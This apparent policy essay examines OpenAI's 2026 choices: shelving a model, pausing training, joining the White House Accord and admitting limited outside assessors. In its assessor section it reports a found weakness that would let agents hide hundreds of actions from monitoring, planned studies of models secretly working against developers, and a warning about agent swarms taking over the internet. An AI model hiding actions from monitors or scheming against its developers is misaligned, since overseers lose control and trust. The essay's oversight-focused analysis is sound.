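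The decision compares well with OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, which went ahead despite some testers' misgivings. OpenAI afterwards promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when other results looked good, and in September 2026 it kept that promise. Altman was chief executive both times, and competition had hardly eased, since Anthropic was by then earning more than OpenAI. Pressure from rivals therefore can't explain why OpenAI became more careful.

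Incentives may explain the change, since a bad release would have harmed OpenAI more after the summer's incidents. Its leaders may also have learned from their mistake, or the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra may have been more obvious than GPT-4o's flattery. Seeing how OpenAI handles a fault like flattery in a year without scandals would help separate these explanations. Whatever the reason, the same company was able to refuse a launch under similar competition, which counts against the view that any developer in its position has to release whatever it has.

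### What waiting cost, and what rivals did

If OpenAI lost little by pausing training, it had slack. The two pauses took up about 25 of the 92 days in the third quarter, yet OpenAI's revenue was 49% higher than in the previous quarter. That growth is weak evidence of slack, because customers were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that the August pause didn't apply to all research or to customer-facing products. OpenAI had kept its income but delayed some of its progress, so any loss would mostly come later.

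OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. The only outside estimate covers one part of the expense, the computing cost of investigating the break-in. Experts in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put that at $4 million to $15 million. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI took in that much revenue in roughly one to three hours.

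The loss from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to put limits on. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. If OpenAI had released the shelved model in October as planned, customers would have had a new top model 17 to 47 days earlier. OpenAI also kept working on the underlying model, so it didn't lose everything it had spent.

OpenAI's rivals didn't visibly wait for it. By the time GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten it on a general index at a lower introductory price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Claude scored 65 on that index, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 60. OpenAI's smaller new model scored 57, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had therefore fallen about eight points behind Claude and recovered about five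 of them with its November release. It also cut its top model's basic prices by 20%, as one would expect from a company trying to win back customers.

These releases don't show whether rivals slowed their training, because a model released in the autumn may have finished most of its training before OpenAI paused. They are also a poor test of the theory that one company's restraint encourages others to hold back, because that theory is about rivals responding to a lasting commitment, and OpenAI presented its pauses as temporary repairs. A competitor that heard about the second pause when OpenAI reported it on 25 September had six days to respond before training resumed.

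By December, OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets. The pauses may have contributed, but there is no good evidence that they did. The autumn does show that a leading developer can delay by several weeks and keep growing, so it can't claim that competition makes a few more weeks of testing impossible. A six-month delay might do more harm, since customers who stayed through the autumn might leave if the developer were eight points behind for that long.

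### Calls for everyone to slow down

In September Anthropic's leaders urged AI companies to develop their models more slowly, and Altman backed the idea. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. If he was right, the companies urgently needed a common rule. The structural explanation predicts that companies that feel trapped in a race will ask for one.

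A company's public support for a rule that would slow every developer is weak evidence that it wants a slower race. A company that wanted one would have supported the rule, but so would a company that wanted to look responsible and didn't expect the rule to pass. Arguing that only a rule for everybody will help also lets a developer keep going at full speed and blame governments for the lack of one.

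Anthropic's statements to investors deserve more weight, since a company can face legal trouble for misleading them. In its filing for the share sale, as in its public appeal, Anthropic said it would slow down if the industry did, but not alone. So it probably wasn't telling the public one thing and shareholders the opposite. But this condition also meant that supporting a slowdown wouldn't reduce the company's growth unless its rivals agreed to one too.

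The filing also gives a commercial reason to want a common rule. Anthropic warned that a serious safety incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not at fault, as Boston 25 News reported. It also warned that other developers might not adopt safety measures like its own, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. After the events of the summer, each company stood to lose more from a disaster, even one caused by a rival, and a larger loss can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. An executive who thought only about profit might therefore sincerely want a rule in October that she wouldn't have wanted in June.

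A company with such a motive can still be a useful ally to the public, but its support may last only as long as the fear of another incident.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

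A company could sign the Accord without losing any training time, so it was not the rule that Anthropic's leaders had asked for a few weeks earlier. Signing it is weak evidence that a company wanted to slow down, though the audits may still reduce risk if the companies carry them out properly.

The calls for restraint may still have been sincere. The companies could sign only what was offered, and Anthropic had complained in February that safety was making little headway with the federal government. Perhaps some of them wanted a binding limit on the pace of AI development and the White House didn't. Until such a limit is offered, executives can support one without consequence. Drafts of the Accord and records of what each company asked for would help show who wanted more and who was relieved to get less.

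### Outside assessors with less than employees' access

If companies are ever to slow down together under a common rule, each will need a way to check that the others have done so. A developer can let in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals to agree. On 12 September, following a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman promised that OpenAI would host independent evaluators with the same level of access as employees.

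In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

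On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which thezvi has described in detail:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
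- Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

These are serious organisations, and no law forced OpenAI to let them in. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may remove confidential information, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal.

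But the assessors don't have the access Altman promised. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment that included past incidents, but was given only a single training run to examine. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main purpose of such evaluators.

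Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, says that during his last week there he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given what Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer. He has a grievance against the company, but the terms OpenAI later announced fit his account.

OpenAI says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that nobody has yet settled the norms for such assessments. Those are reasonable concerns, and a pilot is a sensible way to start. Competition explains some of the caution, because METR and Apollo also work with other developers and a leaked training method could help a rival. It explains much less of the gap between what OpenAI promised and what it did. Thousands of people already have employee access at OpenAI, and any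 of them could leave for a competitor. A few outside assessors under strict contracts would add little to the risk of a leak.

Legal risk may matter more. California and Florida have both sued OpenAI over safety, and anything an assessor writes down could end up in court. A company that limited assessors' access for this reason would still be responding to an incentive, but its aim would be to avoid accountability rather than to protect itself from rivals.

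OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which was an easier standard to meet than Altman's pledge, and did not mention the pledge. If OpenAI had said that full access turned out to be impractical and explained why, outsiders could have judged its reasons. Instead, they have to infer from the agreements' terms that OpenAI has narrowed its promise.

The next agreements will be more informative. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI is still negotiating the scope of another assessment with METR. If OpenAI lets both groups see how it decides whether to release a model and publish what they find, the narrow scope of the earlier agreements will look like ordinary caution.
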